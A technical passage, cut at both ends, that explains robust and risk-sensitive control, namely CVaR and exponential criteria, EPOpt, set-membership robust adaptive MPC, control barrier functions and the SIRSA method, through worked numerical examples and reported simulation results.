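Its logarithm gives log(Q\*/P) = θJ − log E_P[exp(θJ)]. For any Q, splitting log(Q/P) into log(Q/Q\*) + log(Q\*/P) and averaging under Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q\*) + θE_Q[J] − log E_P[exp(θJ)].

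Dividing by θ and rearranging,

E_Q[J] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θJ)] − KL(Q‖Q\*)/θ.

A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when Q = Q\*, where the last term vanishes. This result is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

In the braking example, nature raises the probability of the iciest surface from 25% to about 55%, which increases the average distance to 73 m. Subtracting nature's penalty of 10 m gives the criterion's earlier value of 63 m.

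The identity also guarantees that, whatever the true probabilities Q are, the average distance cannot exceed 63 m plus 50 m times KL(Q‖P). This guarantee weakens gradually as Q diverges from P. If ice occurs 40% of the time in winter and the other surfaces 20% each, the divergence is 0.054 and the bound is 66 m, compared with a true average of 63 m.

The same argument works for a system that runs indefinitely. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which nature replaces the transition probabilities and incurs a penalty for the change at every step.

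### A controller that tolerates a wrong model

Jacobson worked out the exponential criterion for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise in 1973, and Whittle developed the theory in later papers and a 1990 book. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Look at Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give the solution for the system

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where w is noise with unit variance, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu for given weights Q and R. The controller is u = −Kx, with

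K = (R + BᵀUB)⁻¹BᵀUA.

In the ordinary problem, U would be the matrix S, which measures the penalty a deviation will incur from now on. Here, in a form equivalent to the paper's, U⁻¹ = S⁻¹ − 2θDDᵀ. The controller therefore penalizes future deviations more heavily than it would in the ordinary problem, especially in directions that noise can push the state.

This controller also stays stable when the model is wrong, as long as the mismatch is small enough. Engineers measure the mismatch by its H∞ norm, the most it can amplify a signal at any frequency. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the amplifications around it multiply to less than one. Cui and colleagues use this theorem to show that the risk-sensitive controller tolerates every mismatch with a norm up to a bound, √(2θ) in the present notation. Engineers can calculate this bound before switching the system on.

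The system from the previous section, x⁺ = ax + bu with a = b = 1 and a cost of x² + u², shows this effect when unit noise is added. The ordinary optimal gain is 0.62. The risk-sensitive gain with θ = 2/9 is 0.93, which guarantees stability as long as the errors in a and b satisfy √(δa² + δb²) ≤ 0.67. If the true values are a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, a combined error of 0.64, the ordinary controller makes the deviation grow by 13% per step, while the risk-sensitive one shrinks it by 6%. If the model is correct, the risk-sensitive controller's cost of correcting a deviation without further noise is 16% above the minimum.

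Here, greater robustness requires stronger corrections rather than gentler ones, but only up to a limit. As θ approaches ¼, the gain approaches 1 and the guaranteed tolerance approaches 0.71. Beyond θ = ¼, the criterion is infinite for every controller because the engineer has asked for more tolerance than any fixed gain can provide.

### The adversary behind CVaR

CVaR, the average over the worst share α of cases, has a matching adversary. Nature pays nothing for changing the probabilities, but it may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α:

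CVaR_α(Z) = min { E_Q[Z] : Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every outcome x },

where Z is a return. Nature's best strategy is to raise the worst outcome to its cap, then the next worst, until the probabilities add up to one. The outcomes it has used had a total probability of α under P, and each now counts 1/α times as much, so the result is the average over the worst share α.

In the braking example, every surface starts at 25%. For α = ½ the cap is 50%, so the worst-case distribution puts half the probability on each of the two slippery surfaces. For α = 0.3 the cap is 83.3%, so the worst surface gets 83.3% and the second-worst gets the remaining 16.7%. The answers match the 76 m and 93 m obtained earlier from the integral.

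| Criterion | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.6 | μ = 0.8 | Average distance under these probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 53 m |
| Exponential, θ = 0.02 | 54.5% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 11.8% | 73 m (63 m after the penalty) |
| CVaR, α = ½ | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 76 m |
| CVaR, α = 0.3 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 93 m |
| Min–max | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 102 m |

The equivalence extends to sequences of decisions. According to *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Chow and colleagues showed that an MDP with a CVaR criterion is equivalent to a robust MDP with multiplicative changes to the transition probabilities. Planning for such criteria often requires extra state variables, such as one for CVaR that can record how much of the allowed change has already been used.

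An engineer can therefore justify the same controller by a dislike of bad outcomes or by distrust of the model. However, neither adversary can raise a probability that starts at zero. If the designer gave no weight to a friction of 0.1, or left out the slope, no choice of θ or α will make the design account for it.

### Training against the worst cases

No formula gives a robust controller for a legged robot, so engineers have to train one in simulation. One approach is adversarial training, in which a second learner is trained to make the first one fail. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes two forms. One trains an adversary policy, and the other trains the environment model itself to make pessimistic predictions. Cui and colleagues use a similar structure in their algorithm for linear systems. The inner loop finds the worst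 disturbance for the current controller, and the outer loop improves the controller against it. They prove that both loops converge.

The proof relies on linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When the policy and the adversary are both neural networks, the adversary may fail to find the worst disturbance, and the trained policy will then look safer than it is. Engineers therefore get a test result instead of a robustness guarantee, though they can still get it before deployment.

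*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) does not use the second network. Its algorithm draws 240 contexts from a distribution over the simulator's parameters, runs the policy once in each, and improves the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns. Keeping the worst tenth gives each of those runs ten times its original weight, just as the CVaR adversary does at α = 0.1.

The algorithm uses every run for the first 100 updates, because a policy trained only on its failures would have no successes to learn from. It also departs slightly from the stated objective, which ranks contexts by their average return. The algorithm ranks single runs instead, so a context can count among the worst because of one unlucky run.

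The main tests used a simulated one-legged hopper with uncertain torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. With policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, the hopper fell over when the mass was even slightly different. With a policy trained at α = 0.1 on masses centred on 6, it hopped well across almost the whole range from 3 to 9.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then compared several values of α, testing each policy on a grid of parameter values:

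| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1710 | 414 | 1323 |
| All runs (α = 1) | 3224 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Worst half (α = 0.5) | 3122 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Worst tenth (α = 0.1) | 3063 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Worst twentieth (α = 0.05) | 2889 | 2633 | 2939 |

Most of the gain in mean return comes from training on varied environments. The row for α = 1 shows ordinary domain randomization, which trains one controller on many simulated environments with randomly drawn parameters. This nearly doubles the mean return of the single-model policy. Lowering α to 0.1 makes the controller more cautious, which reduces the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile.

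More caution doesn't always improve results, even in the bad cases. The 10th percentile is lower at α = 0.05 than at α = 0.1. The results also don't change smoothly with α. Training on the worst half did slightly worse than training on everything by all three measures. A designer would have to find a good α by trial.

Another experiment kept the torso mass at 6 in every training run and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied in training. Training on some kinds of variation evidently helps with others, but this result gives no bound on how far that benefit extends.

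### Refitting the training distribution

EPOpt also uses data from the target system to update its training distribution. After the robust policy runs once on the target, the algorithm samples many candidate contexts. It weights each context by the likelihood of the observed run under that context times the context's probability under the current belief, divided by the probability of sampling that context. It then fits a Gaussian to the weighted samples and trains the policy on this new distribution before the next run.

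Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from most of the initial distribution. After five runs on the target, the policy's return passed 2500, roughly the level at which the hopper keeps moving without falling, and after 11 runs the policy performed well. They report that a standard learning method starting from random weights would need more than 20,000 runs to do as well.

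That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only the runs on the target and ignores the simulated ones. The target was also a simulator of the same kind, so the correct context existed and the algorithm could find it. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that sampling becomes computationally demanding as the number of parameters grows, and that sampling from the initial belief works poorly if that belief gives the true context a very low probability.

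The policy stays fixed during each run, so refitting the distribution after the run ends does not help a robot that must cope with an unfamiliar load in the first few seconds.

### The width of the set

The usual objection to robust control is that every choice of set has a drawback. A wide set produces a controller that gives up performance almost everywhere to protect against a case that may never occur, which Rigter names as a shortcoming of the approach. Two examples are the car that brakes at 133 m with new brakes and the single policy for every context that performed worse than rapid motor adaptation in simulation. A narrow set gives better performance but may leave out the real system, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

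The second half of this objection is a weak argument for trusting estimates. Certainty equivalence amounts to using a set with one member, which almost certainly excludes the true system. A robust designer can at least choose the width of the set from data and state the probability that it is too narrow.

The defence succeeds only partly against the charge of excessive caution. Some of the caution comes from making the set rectangular for computational convenience. CVaR and the exponential criterion also let the designer choose smaller degrees of protection, and in the hopper tests, giving up 5% of the mean return provided a great deal of it. But neither helps the car with new brakes. As long as worn brakes remain a serious possibility, a designer who sets a single braking distance must either allow for them or accept the risk.

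For some sets of environments, no fixed controller works. For example, in the system x⁺ = 1.5x + bu, the actuator may be wired backwards, so b is either 1 or −1. The controller u = −kx stabilizes the system with b = 1 only if k is between 0.5 and 2.5, and with b = −1 only if k is between −2.5 and −0.5. No gain satisfies both conditions. But a single input that is large compared with the noise would reveal the sign of b.

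The min–max problem in robust control ranges over all policies, including one that pushes first and then picks its gain, just as the best policy at the junction tossed its coin only once. But such a policy uses its history to rule out contexts, and it is robust only to those that remain.

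## Shrinking a guaranteed set and staying safe for all of it

Set-membership identification requires a firm limit on the disturbances. It uses logic alone to rule out any parameter value that could have produced the latest measurement only with a disturbance above that limit, and it keeps the rest as the uncertainty set. A robust controller that protects against everything in the set can become less cautious as the set shrinks. It provably stays safe throughout, provided the limit is right.

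### Ruling out parameter values

Suppose a cart's position in metres follows

x⁺ = x + bu + w,

where u is the push that the controller chooses, b is the unknown effect of a unit push, and w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The engineer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. From x = 0, a push of u = 1 takes the cart to 1.05. So b + w = 1.05, and b must lie between 0.95 and 1.15. A single push has removed four fifths of the interval.

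A gentle push of u = 0.1 is much less useful, because the reading then places b only within an interval of width 2, twice as wide as the engineer's starting interval. If the cart moves to 0.1, the new interval is [0, 2], which rules out none of the starting values. If the cart happens to move to 0.2, b must be at least 1, because a smaller b could not have moved it that far.

For a linear system with several unknown parameters θ and a set W of allowed disturbances, the values that fit the latest measurement are

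Δₖ = {θ : xₖ − A(θ)xₖ₋₁ − B(θ)uₖ₋₁ ∈ W}.

Control engineers usually write the uncertainty set as Θ. The new set is the part of the old one that fits:

Θₖ = Θₖ₋₁ ∩ Δₖ.

*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020), which also chooses inputs partly for what they reveal, calls this the feasible parameter set.

Extreme disturbances are the informative ones here, whereas a least-squares estimate improves because disturbances average out. Repeated pushes of u = 1 narrow the interval for b to a point only if w comes arbitrarily close to both 0.1 and −0.1. If w never exceeds 0.05 in either direction, the interval never gets narrower than 0.1. More generally, Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer (2019) show in *Robust MPC with recursive model update* that the set shrinks to the true parameters with probability one if the inputs are persistently exciting and the disturbances are independent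 and range over all of W. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) has a similar result for sets of fixed complexity, which take less memory and computation.

Without enough excitation, the set stays wide in the directions the data do not constrain. In the earlier example where feedback hid b, a set-membership method would keep both the true parameter pair and the wrong pair that least squares returned. A controller that must be safe for both pairs could not use the gain that drove the system into the wall.

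### Planning for everything that remains

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first, measures the result and plans again. Robust adaptive MPC adds set-membership identification to this loop. The controller of Lorenzen and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Measure the state and discard the parameter values that no longer fit.
2. Find the plans that keep every constraint for every remaining parameter value and every allowed disturbance.
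3. Among those plans, choose the one with the lowest predicted cost for a single best estimate of the parameters.
4. Apply the first input.

For the second step, the controller computes a tube, which is a sequence of sets containing every state the system could reach under the plan. Suppose there is a wall at 1.6 m. Before the first push, u = 1 could take the cart anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 m, so u = 1 is the largest safe push. After the reading of 1.05, the same push from the same starting point could take it only 0.85 to 1.25 m. The next time the cart starts from zero, the controller can push harder, up to u = 1.5/1.15, or about 1.30. The distance the cart is certain to cover in one step rises from 0.4 to 1.14 m.

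In this example, the interval for b shrank by 80%, but the tube for a push of 1 shrank by only two thirds, from 1.2 to 0.4 m, because the disturbance accounts for 0.2 m of the tube no matter what the controller learns.

The third step is certainty equivalence, restricted to plans that are already safe. After every measurement, Lorenzen and colleagues slightly correct the point estimate in proportion to the prediction error. A bad estimate can make the controller waste effort, but it cannot make the cart hit the wall. An earlier version of their method minimised the worst-case cost instead, which let them bound the eventual deviation only in terms of the largest disturbances allowed. The new version bounds it in terms of the disturbances that actually occur.

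### Why a safe plan always remains

A plan that looks only a few steps ahead can satisfy every constraint and still lead to an accident. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m away has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time even on dry tarmac. Every plan must therefore end in a terminal set, a region in which a known fallback controller keeps the system safe for ever. The cart has a simple fallback, because a push of −0.2 cancels the largest disturbance towards the wall even if b is only 0.5.

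With this requirement, a safe plan at one step guarantees a safe plan at the next. Suppose the controller has a plan that is safe for every parameter in Θₖ. The true parameter is in Θₖ and the disturbance is within its limit, so the next state falls inside the tube. The controller can then drop the first input, which it has already used, and add one step of the fallback at the end. The resulting plan is safe for every parameter in Θₖ, and therefore for every parameter in its subset Θₖ₊₁. The planner may find a better plan, but this one is always available.

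Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Lorenzen and colleagues prove it for linear systems, and Köhler, Kötting and colleagues prove it for a class of nonlinear systems in *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019).

The argument holds only if the set never grows. The exact intersection can gain faces with every measurement, without limit, so Lorenzen and colleagues fix the directions of the faces in advance and only move them inwards. Köhler and colleagues enclose the remaining values in a hypercube, a cube with as many dimensions as there are parameters. If the smallest enclosing cube sticks out of the previous one, their algorithm shifts it back inside.

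Cubes take little computation, but they can discard much of what the controller has learnt, because every side has to be as long as the widest remaining range. In the braking car example, suppose brake strength and friction are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A light press identifies brake strength, but the cube keeps its full size because friction is still unknown. A set with separately adjustable faces would shrink along the brake-strength axis.

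The proof also needs a safe plan at the first step, before the controller has learnt anything. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore assume that a single feedback gain stabilises the system for every parameter in the initial set. They acknowledge that this is restrictive compared with most adaptive control, but consider it generally unavoidable if state constraints must hold robustly. Learning in this framework therefore improves the performance of a system that the engineer could already keep safe. The method cannot start on the earlier system whose actuator may be wired backwards, because no single gain stabilises both possibilities, even though a single input could show which way the actuator is wired.

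### The gain in simulation

Lorenzen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system with two state variables and three unknown parameters, each between −1 and 1. The controller kept one variable above −0.3, as required, despite disturbances of up to 0.1. In a second test, they forced the input to keep varying, so the state moved in a cycle instead of settling at zero. The controller shifted the whole cycle away from the constraint so that the state had room to move, and the uncertainty set shrank towards a point over 500 steps. They do not report how much the shrinking set improved performance.

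Köhler and colleagues simulated a system with two parameters, each known in advance to within about 1%. After 40 steps, the sides of the cube of possible parameter values were about 2.5% of their original length. This made the tube at the end of the planning horizon more than 55% smaller. Much of the remaining size was due to disturbances, which learning cannot remove. The cost over the first 50 steps was 3.5% lower than with a robust controller that did not adapt.

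A gain of 3.5% is modest, but an initial uncertainty of 1% leaves little to learn. They kept it that small mainly because their condition for the terminal set can be overly strict. We can therefore infer little from the example about a robot that picks up a load of unknown weight.

The other comparison shows how much the tube's construction matters. An older method bounds how fast nearby states separate with a single worst-case factor, 1.27 per step in this example. A small initial error can then grow about 400-fold over 25 steps. With a one-step horizon, both methods found safe plans from roughly 40% of the allowed states. With 25 steps, the newer method found them from 88% and the older one from none, because the older method's bounds had become so loose that no plan could satisfy them.

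In *Robust Adaptive Tube Model Predictive Control*, Lu and Cannon connect learning to long-run performance more directly by proving bounds on the eventual state of a linear system that depend explicitly on the identified parameter set.

### One inequality in place of a plan

In the simulations by Lorenzen and colleagues, planning typically took about 0.07 seconds per step, or 0.10 seconds when they forced the input to vary. The walking robot described earlier acts every 0.01 seconds. A control barrier function needs much less computation. It is a function h of the state that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the boundary, and the controller may use only inputs for which

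dh/dt ≥ −βh, with β > 0.

The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

Lopez, Slotine and How extended this idea to unknown parameters with robust adaptive control barrier functions. A drone near a wall illustrates the principle. Let h be its distance from the wall, u its commanded speed away from the wall, and θ an unknown steady wind, so that dh/dt = u + θ. The controller keeps an estimate θ̂, and set-membership identification guarantees that the error is at most E. Now consider

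H = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2κ),

where κ sets the speed at which the estimate changes. If the controller lowers θ̂ at the rate κ, the unknown wind cancels out:

dH/dt = u + θ − (θ − θ̂) = u + θ̂.

The controller cannot compute H without knowing θ, but it knows that H is at least h − E²/(2κ). It therefore chooses u so that

u + θ̂ ≥ −β(h − E²/(2κ)).

The right-hand side is at least −βH. If H starts positive, it stays positive, and so does h, which is never smaller than H.

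In this example, θ̂ falls to the lowest wind that the set allows and then stops. It protects the drone but does not measure the wind. Learning shrinks the set, and as E shrinks, the extra margin E²/(2κ) falls with the square of E. With κ = 5, the margin is 0.1 m for E = 1 and 0.004 m for E = 0.2. A larger κ also reduces the margin, but it makes the estimate, and therefore the commands, change more abruptly.

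Finding a suitable h can be the hard part. For the braking car, a natural candidate is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance for the lowest μ still in the set. Light braking leaves the lowest μ at 0.2, so the car gains nothing from the barrier's ability to adapt.

### Accepting some violations

Some recent methods tolerate occasional violations to be less cautious. Li (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification*, requires only that the long-run share of steps that violate a constraint stay below a chosen level. The controller tightens its constraints by two amounts. To set the first, it searches for dangerous sequences of disturbances and parameter changes using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction. It then simulates the worst candidates and finds a box that contains the resulting errors.

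The second amount is a safety margin, which should rise when violations are too frequent and fall when they are rarer than necessary. Because violations are rare, the margin also responds to near misses. The update subtracts the recent average rate of near misses, so their effect cancels out in the long run and they serve mainly as an early warning when conditions change.

Li's box can grow, so the subset argument does not apply. A slack variable, which lets the planner relax constraints at a high penalty, keeps the planning problem solvable but doesn't keep the system safe. To prove that plans without slack continue to exist, Li assumes that the new error sets always fit inside those the previous plan allowed for. This assumption is hard to satisfy when disturbances suddenly increase, which is the situation the method is meant to handle. The printed formula for the safety margin also has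 the wrong sign, so it lowers the margin after a violation, contrary to Li's description. The convergence proof reaches its conclusion by changing a sign partway through.

The reported results are still good. Li simulated a DC–DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another, for 110,000 steps, with disturbances from 0.5 to 2.5 times their baseline size. With a target of 99%, the controller satisfied the constraint on almost exactly 99% of steps at every disturbance level, while one of the two competing methods fell to 85%. Neither competing method used set-membership identification, so the test does not show what a designer would gain by giving up the stricter guarantee.

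Two papers from 2026 limit the probability distribution of the uncertainty instead of its size, assuming that the true distribution lies within a certain Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026), the reference comes from data, and the controller guards mainly against the disturbance directions most likely to violate a constraint. The method does not identify parameters.

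*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) is closer to the set-membership approach. Its planner uses L1 adaptive control, which quickly estimates and cancels model errors, to certify how far the real system's distribution can be from the model's. The planner then imposes CVaR safety constraints over all distributions within that distance. Both guarantees depend on an assumed limit and no longer hold if the true distribution lies further away.

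### When a disturbance exceeds the limit

The set-membership proofs fail if the set excludes the true parameter, which can happen after a single disturbance above the limit. Suppose the cart's true b is 1.3 and a gust of −0.25 strikes during the first push. The cart again ends at 1.05, and the controller again computes a range for b of 0.95 to 1.15. The next time the cart starts from zero, the controller treats a push of 1.30 as safe. That push takes the cart to about 1.7 m, through the wall at 1.6 m, even with no disturbance. A robust controller that never updated its set would have pushed no harder than 1, and the cart would have stopped at 1.3 m.

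A large gust can also cause a controller that does not learn to fail, but it leaves that controller's uncertainty set intact for the next step. In set-membership identification the error is permanent because the set never grows, and later measurements can reinforce it. If a second push of 1 from zero meets an ordinary disturbance of −0.1, the cart moves to 1.20 and the interval narrows to [1.10, 1.15]. A third push with no disturbance gives [1.20, 1.40], which does not overlap the set, and this is the first evidence that something is wrong.

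Besides a gust, the excess can come from an effect missing from the model, such as the slope of a road, or from a change in the parameters themselves, since both act as part of the disturbance. In *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time varying MIMO systems*, Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019) acknowledge that their earlier set-membership scheme loses its guarantees when the dynamics vary over time.

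The simplest defence is a higher disturbance limit. With a limit of 0.25, the controller would have kept b = 1.3 in its set. But the largest safe first push would have been 0.9, and a measurement at that push narrows b only to an interval of width 0.56. If real disturbances never exceed 0.1, repeating the push cannot narrow the interval below 0.33. A higher limit can also make the design impossible. In the example by Köhler and colleagues, the limit could rise to only about 1.3 or 1.5 times its assumed value, depending on the version, before the terminal condition failed.

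Another defence lets the set grow slowly. For drifting parameters, Lorenzen and colleagues widen the set after each measurement by the most the parameters could have changed in one step, though never beyond the initial set. Each plan also allows for future widening, so a safe plan continues to exist. In their simulation, the set kept changing position, shape and size instead of shrinking to a point. Widening can bring back a wrongly excluded value, but only at the assumed rate of drift. At 0.01 per step, the cart's interval would need at least 15 steps to extend from 1.15 to 1.3.

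An engineer can also restore the initial set whenever a measurement contradicts the current one. This comes too late if the system has already relied on the smaller set. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, and its measurements have ruled out μ = 0.2. It needs 51 m to stop on the worst remaining surface. If a contradiction then brings μ = 0.2 back, the worst-case stopping distance becomes 102 m, and no safe plan exists.

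Lorenzen and colleagues describe two earlier designs, one by Aswani and colleagues and one by Di Cairano, that avoid the problem by never shrinking the set used for the constraints. Identification improves only the model that predicts cost. Because the set stays fixed, an unusual disturbance can't exclude the true parameter, but the controller also never becomes less cautious. In the cart example, it would never push harder than 1 from zero, however precisely it had measured b.

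Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so the engineer has to use a set that contains the true parameter with high probability. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, take this approach to cooling Google's data centres. They start from an action already known to be safe, such as very high fan speed and water flow, and gradually widen the range of actions around it. They allow an action only if it is safe for every model in the set. They also warn that the small chance of a violation in each run adds up over many runs.

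## SIRSA: identification and risk-sensitive control in one learned policy

Set-membership controllers need the system's equations, a firm limit on disturbances and a safe initial controller. An engineer who wants a robot arm to fit pegs into holes usually has none of these, but she may have a simulator. Xie and colleagues' method, System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation (SIRSA), also narrows the uncertainty set as data arrive and guards against the uncertainty that remains, but it uses trained neural networks for both. It has no safety proof, so the evidence for it is experimental.

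### One peg and one attempt

In the peg task introduced earlier, a simulated arm with seven joints chooses between a near box for small pegs and a far box for all sizes. The arm has 50 time steps, enough to try only one box. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the peg is in a hole and 0 otherwise, so inserting the peg sooner gives a higher total reward.

The peg's size and the arm's step size are both unknown. The step size scales how far the joints move in response to a command, and it ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so the same command can move one arm three times as far as another. Xie and colleagues point out that the step size can be identified within a few steps, but the peg's size can be identified only by trying a box, when there is no time left to use the information.

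Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm can reach the near box with 40 steps left and the far box with 25 left. If the peg fits the near hole with probability p, going there earns 40p on average, which beats the far box when p is above 62.5%. A worst-case criterion picks the far box unless the near fit is certain. CVaR falls between these criteria, scoring the near box at 40(1 − (1 − p)/α) when the chance of a misfit is no more than α. The arm should then choose the near box only if p is at least about 81% for α = ½, or about 91% for α = ¼.

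An arm that acted only on its best estimate of the peg's size would go to the near box whenever that estimate was smaller than the hole. It might go there when the chance of a fit was barely above 50%, which is a poor choice even if only the average outcome matters.

### Contexts that look alike

For Xie and colleagues, a context c is non-identifiable under a policy π if, for histories h of a given length, some other context c′ satisfies

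P(h | c, π) = P(h | c′, π).

Many parameters meet this definition harmlessly. An arm without a camera can't tell a red peg from a blue one, but it doesn't need to. So they add a measure of how much a confusion would cost. Let π\*(c) be the best policy for context c, G(π, c) the return of policy π in that context, and C′ the set of contexts that look the same as c while the agent follows π\*(c). The gap is

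D(c) = max { G(π\*(c), c) − G(π\*(c′), c) : c′ in C′ }.

A context is critical if its gap is large. In the invented example, until the arm commits to a box, a large peg has a gap of 25 because the policy for small pegs would earn nothing with it. A small peg has a gap of 15 (40 minus 25). The peg's colour has a gap of zero.

The paper's stated aim is to make the largest gap as small as possible. This is minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best one for the same context. The SIRSA algorithm instead maximises a CVaR of the return, and the two objectives can favour different choices. Suppose the far box took so long to reach that it earned only 15. It would still have the better worst-case return, 15 compared with 0, so with a low enough α, SIRSA would send the arm there. But choosing the far box would forgo 25 if the peg was small, while choosing the near box would forgo only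 15 if the peg was large, so minimax regret would favour the near box.

### One policy for many uncertainty sets

The robust policies described earlier each suit one uncertainty set, so a different set calls for a different policy. One workshop may have measured its pegs carefully and know little about its arm, while another has calibrated its arm and never measured a peg. Xie and colleagues call the task of serving both with a single policy multi-set robustness. The policy π(a | s, Ξ) receives the uncertainty set Ξ as an input alongside the state, and training maximises

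E_Ξ [ CVaR_α of the return over contexts in Ξ ],

where the average runs over many different sets. In most of their tasks, they trained on 80 sets with 10 contexts drawn from each.

A policy of this kind also makes it possible to combine identification with caution. The set changes whenever the agent learns something, and nobody can retrain a policy between steps, so the policy must already have a good response to whatever set the identifier produces.

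The universal policy of Yu and colleagues received a single context, so its input could be the same for a precise measurement and a vague average. SIRSA's policy also receives the width of the set, so it can choose the near box when the peg's size is known to be 0.0175 and the far box when the size is known only to be between 0.0155 and 0.0195.

### The algorithm

SIRSA describes a set by two lists of numbers, a centre μ and a width σ for each hidden parameter. At the start of a run the environment supplies an initial set. Four neural networks then each predict the context from the current set and the recent history. Their training minimises the squared error between the prediction and the true context, which the simulator provides. The new set is

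μ′ = the mean of the four predictions, σ′ = their standard deviation,

and it replaces the old one as input at the next step.

Suppose the four networks predict step sizes of 0.98, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01, and peg sizes of 0.015, 0.016, 0.019 and 0.020. The new set is then 1.00 ± 0.01 for the step size and 0.0175 ± 0.002 for the peg size. The policy can now command the joints precisely while remaining cautious about which box to choose. The example assumes that the networks disagree about what the arm's observations cannot determine, but their training objective does not require this.

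Unlike a set-membership method, SIRSA does not require each new set to lie inside the old one. It can therefore reverse a mistaken exclusion, but the argument that a safe plan always remains no longer applies.

To improve the policy, SIRSA uses a critic, a network Q(s, a, c) that predicts the return from taking action a in state s when the context is c. The critic is told the context and the policy is not. Each policy update has four steps:

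1. Draw 50 contexts from the current set.
2. Ask the critic how well the policy's action would turn out in each.
3. Sort the 50 scores and keep the lowest share α.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the average of those scores.

In the invented example, if 35 of the 50 pegs drawn would fit the near hole, heading there scores 28 on average, compared with 25 for the far box. With α = ½, the update keeps only the worst half of the draws, which are 15 misfits worth nothing and 10 fits worth 40 each. Their average is 16, so the policy learns to head for the far box.

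The update only approximates CVaR. CVaR ranks contexts by the return of the whole run, while the algorithm ranks them again in every state. The policy may therefore guard against different sets of contexts early and late in a run, which can make it more pessimistic than CVaR requires.

Training begins with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that improves a policy and a critic together and maximises the average. For the peg task, SIRSA switches to the CVaR update halfway through 300,000 iterations. EPOpt, the method that trains on the worst share of simulated runs, also starts by maximising the average. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and running SIRSA takes only a few passes through small networks at each step.

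### Identification and robustness tested apart

Xie and colleagues designed one task to show when each half of the method is useful. A point has to pass a circular obstacle to reach a goal. Its reward at each step is 1, minus 8 times its sideways distance from the straight line, minus another 1 if it is inside the obstacle. A sideways distance of 0.075 lowers the reward by 0.6 per step and a distance of 0.025 lowers it by 0.2, so the ideal path just clears the obstacle's edge.

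In one version only the forward speed is unknown, and a single step shows it. In the other, only the size of the obstacle is unknown, and the point has to touch the obstacle to learn about it. Xie and colleagues compared a policy that identifies the context and maximises the average with a version of EPOpt that receives the initial uncertainty set and never updates it. The scores are worst-case returns:

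| Unknown parameter | Identification alone | Set-conditioned EPOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle size | 37.7 ± 0.4 | 39.4 ± 0.5 |
| Speed | 37.9 ± 0.0 | 37.3 ± 0.1 |

Each method did best where one would expect, by modest margins of 1.7 and 0.6 points, both larger than twice their standard errors. In the paths that Xie and colleagues show, identification alone tends to cut into the obstacle, and set-conditioned EPOpt follows the edge of the largest obstacle in the set even when the real one is much smaller. SIRSA mostly steers between the two, though in one run it touched the obstacle before correcting its path.

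That correction was possible because touching the obstacle does little harm and the state records the contact, so the policy can identify the obstacle's size by touching it. The peg-inserting arm, by contrast, has no time to use what a failed attempt reveals.

### Scores on new uncertainty sets

The main comparison covers four simulated tasks. Two are the peg and the obstacle course, which now has both speed and obstacle size unknown. The other two are Minitaur, a small four-legged walker, and Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. The legged robots have unknown masses, and one leg or joint fails to respond to commands with an unknown probability. Half-Cheetah also has unknown joint friction.

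For each task, Xie and colleagues built 20 new uncertainty sets centred on contexts absent from training. They drew 50 contexts from each set, ran the policy in each context, and recorded the lowest and average returns. They repeated this evaluation with 10 independently trained policies per method.

Identification alone is SIRSA without CVaR, trained on the average return. Worst Cases Policy Gradients (WCPG) calculates CVaR by assuming that returns follow a bell curve. Both EPOpt and WCPG appear in two versions, one trained for the full range of contexts and one that also receives the initial set. The policy ensemble draws five contexts from the initial set and blends the actions suited to each. The last row is a policy that receives the true context. The table gives worst-case returns with their standard errors:

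| Policy | Obstacle course | Minitaur | Half-Cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRSA | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 187.8 ± 7.6 | 4146 ± 112 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
| Identification alone | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 174.0 ± 10.8 | 3774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |
| Set-conditioned EPOpt | 37.1 ± 0.5 | 183.1 ± 7.5 | 3806 ± 224 | 70.6 ± 3.6 |
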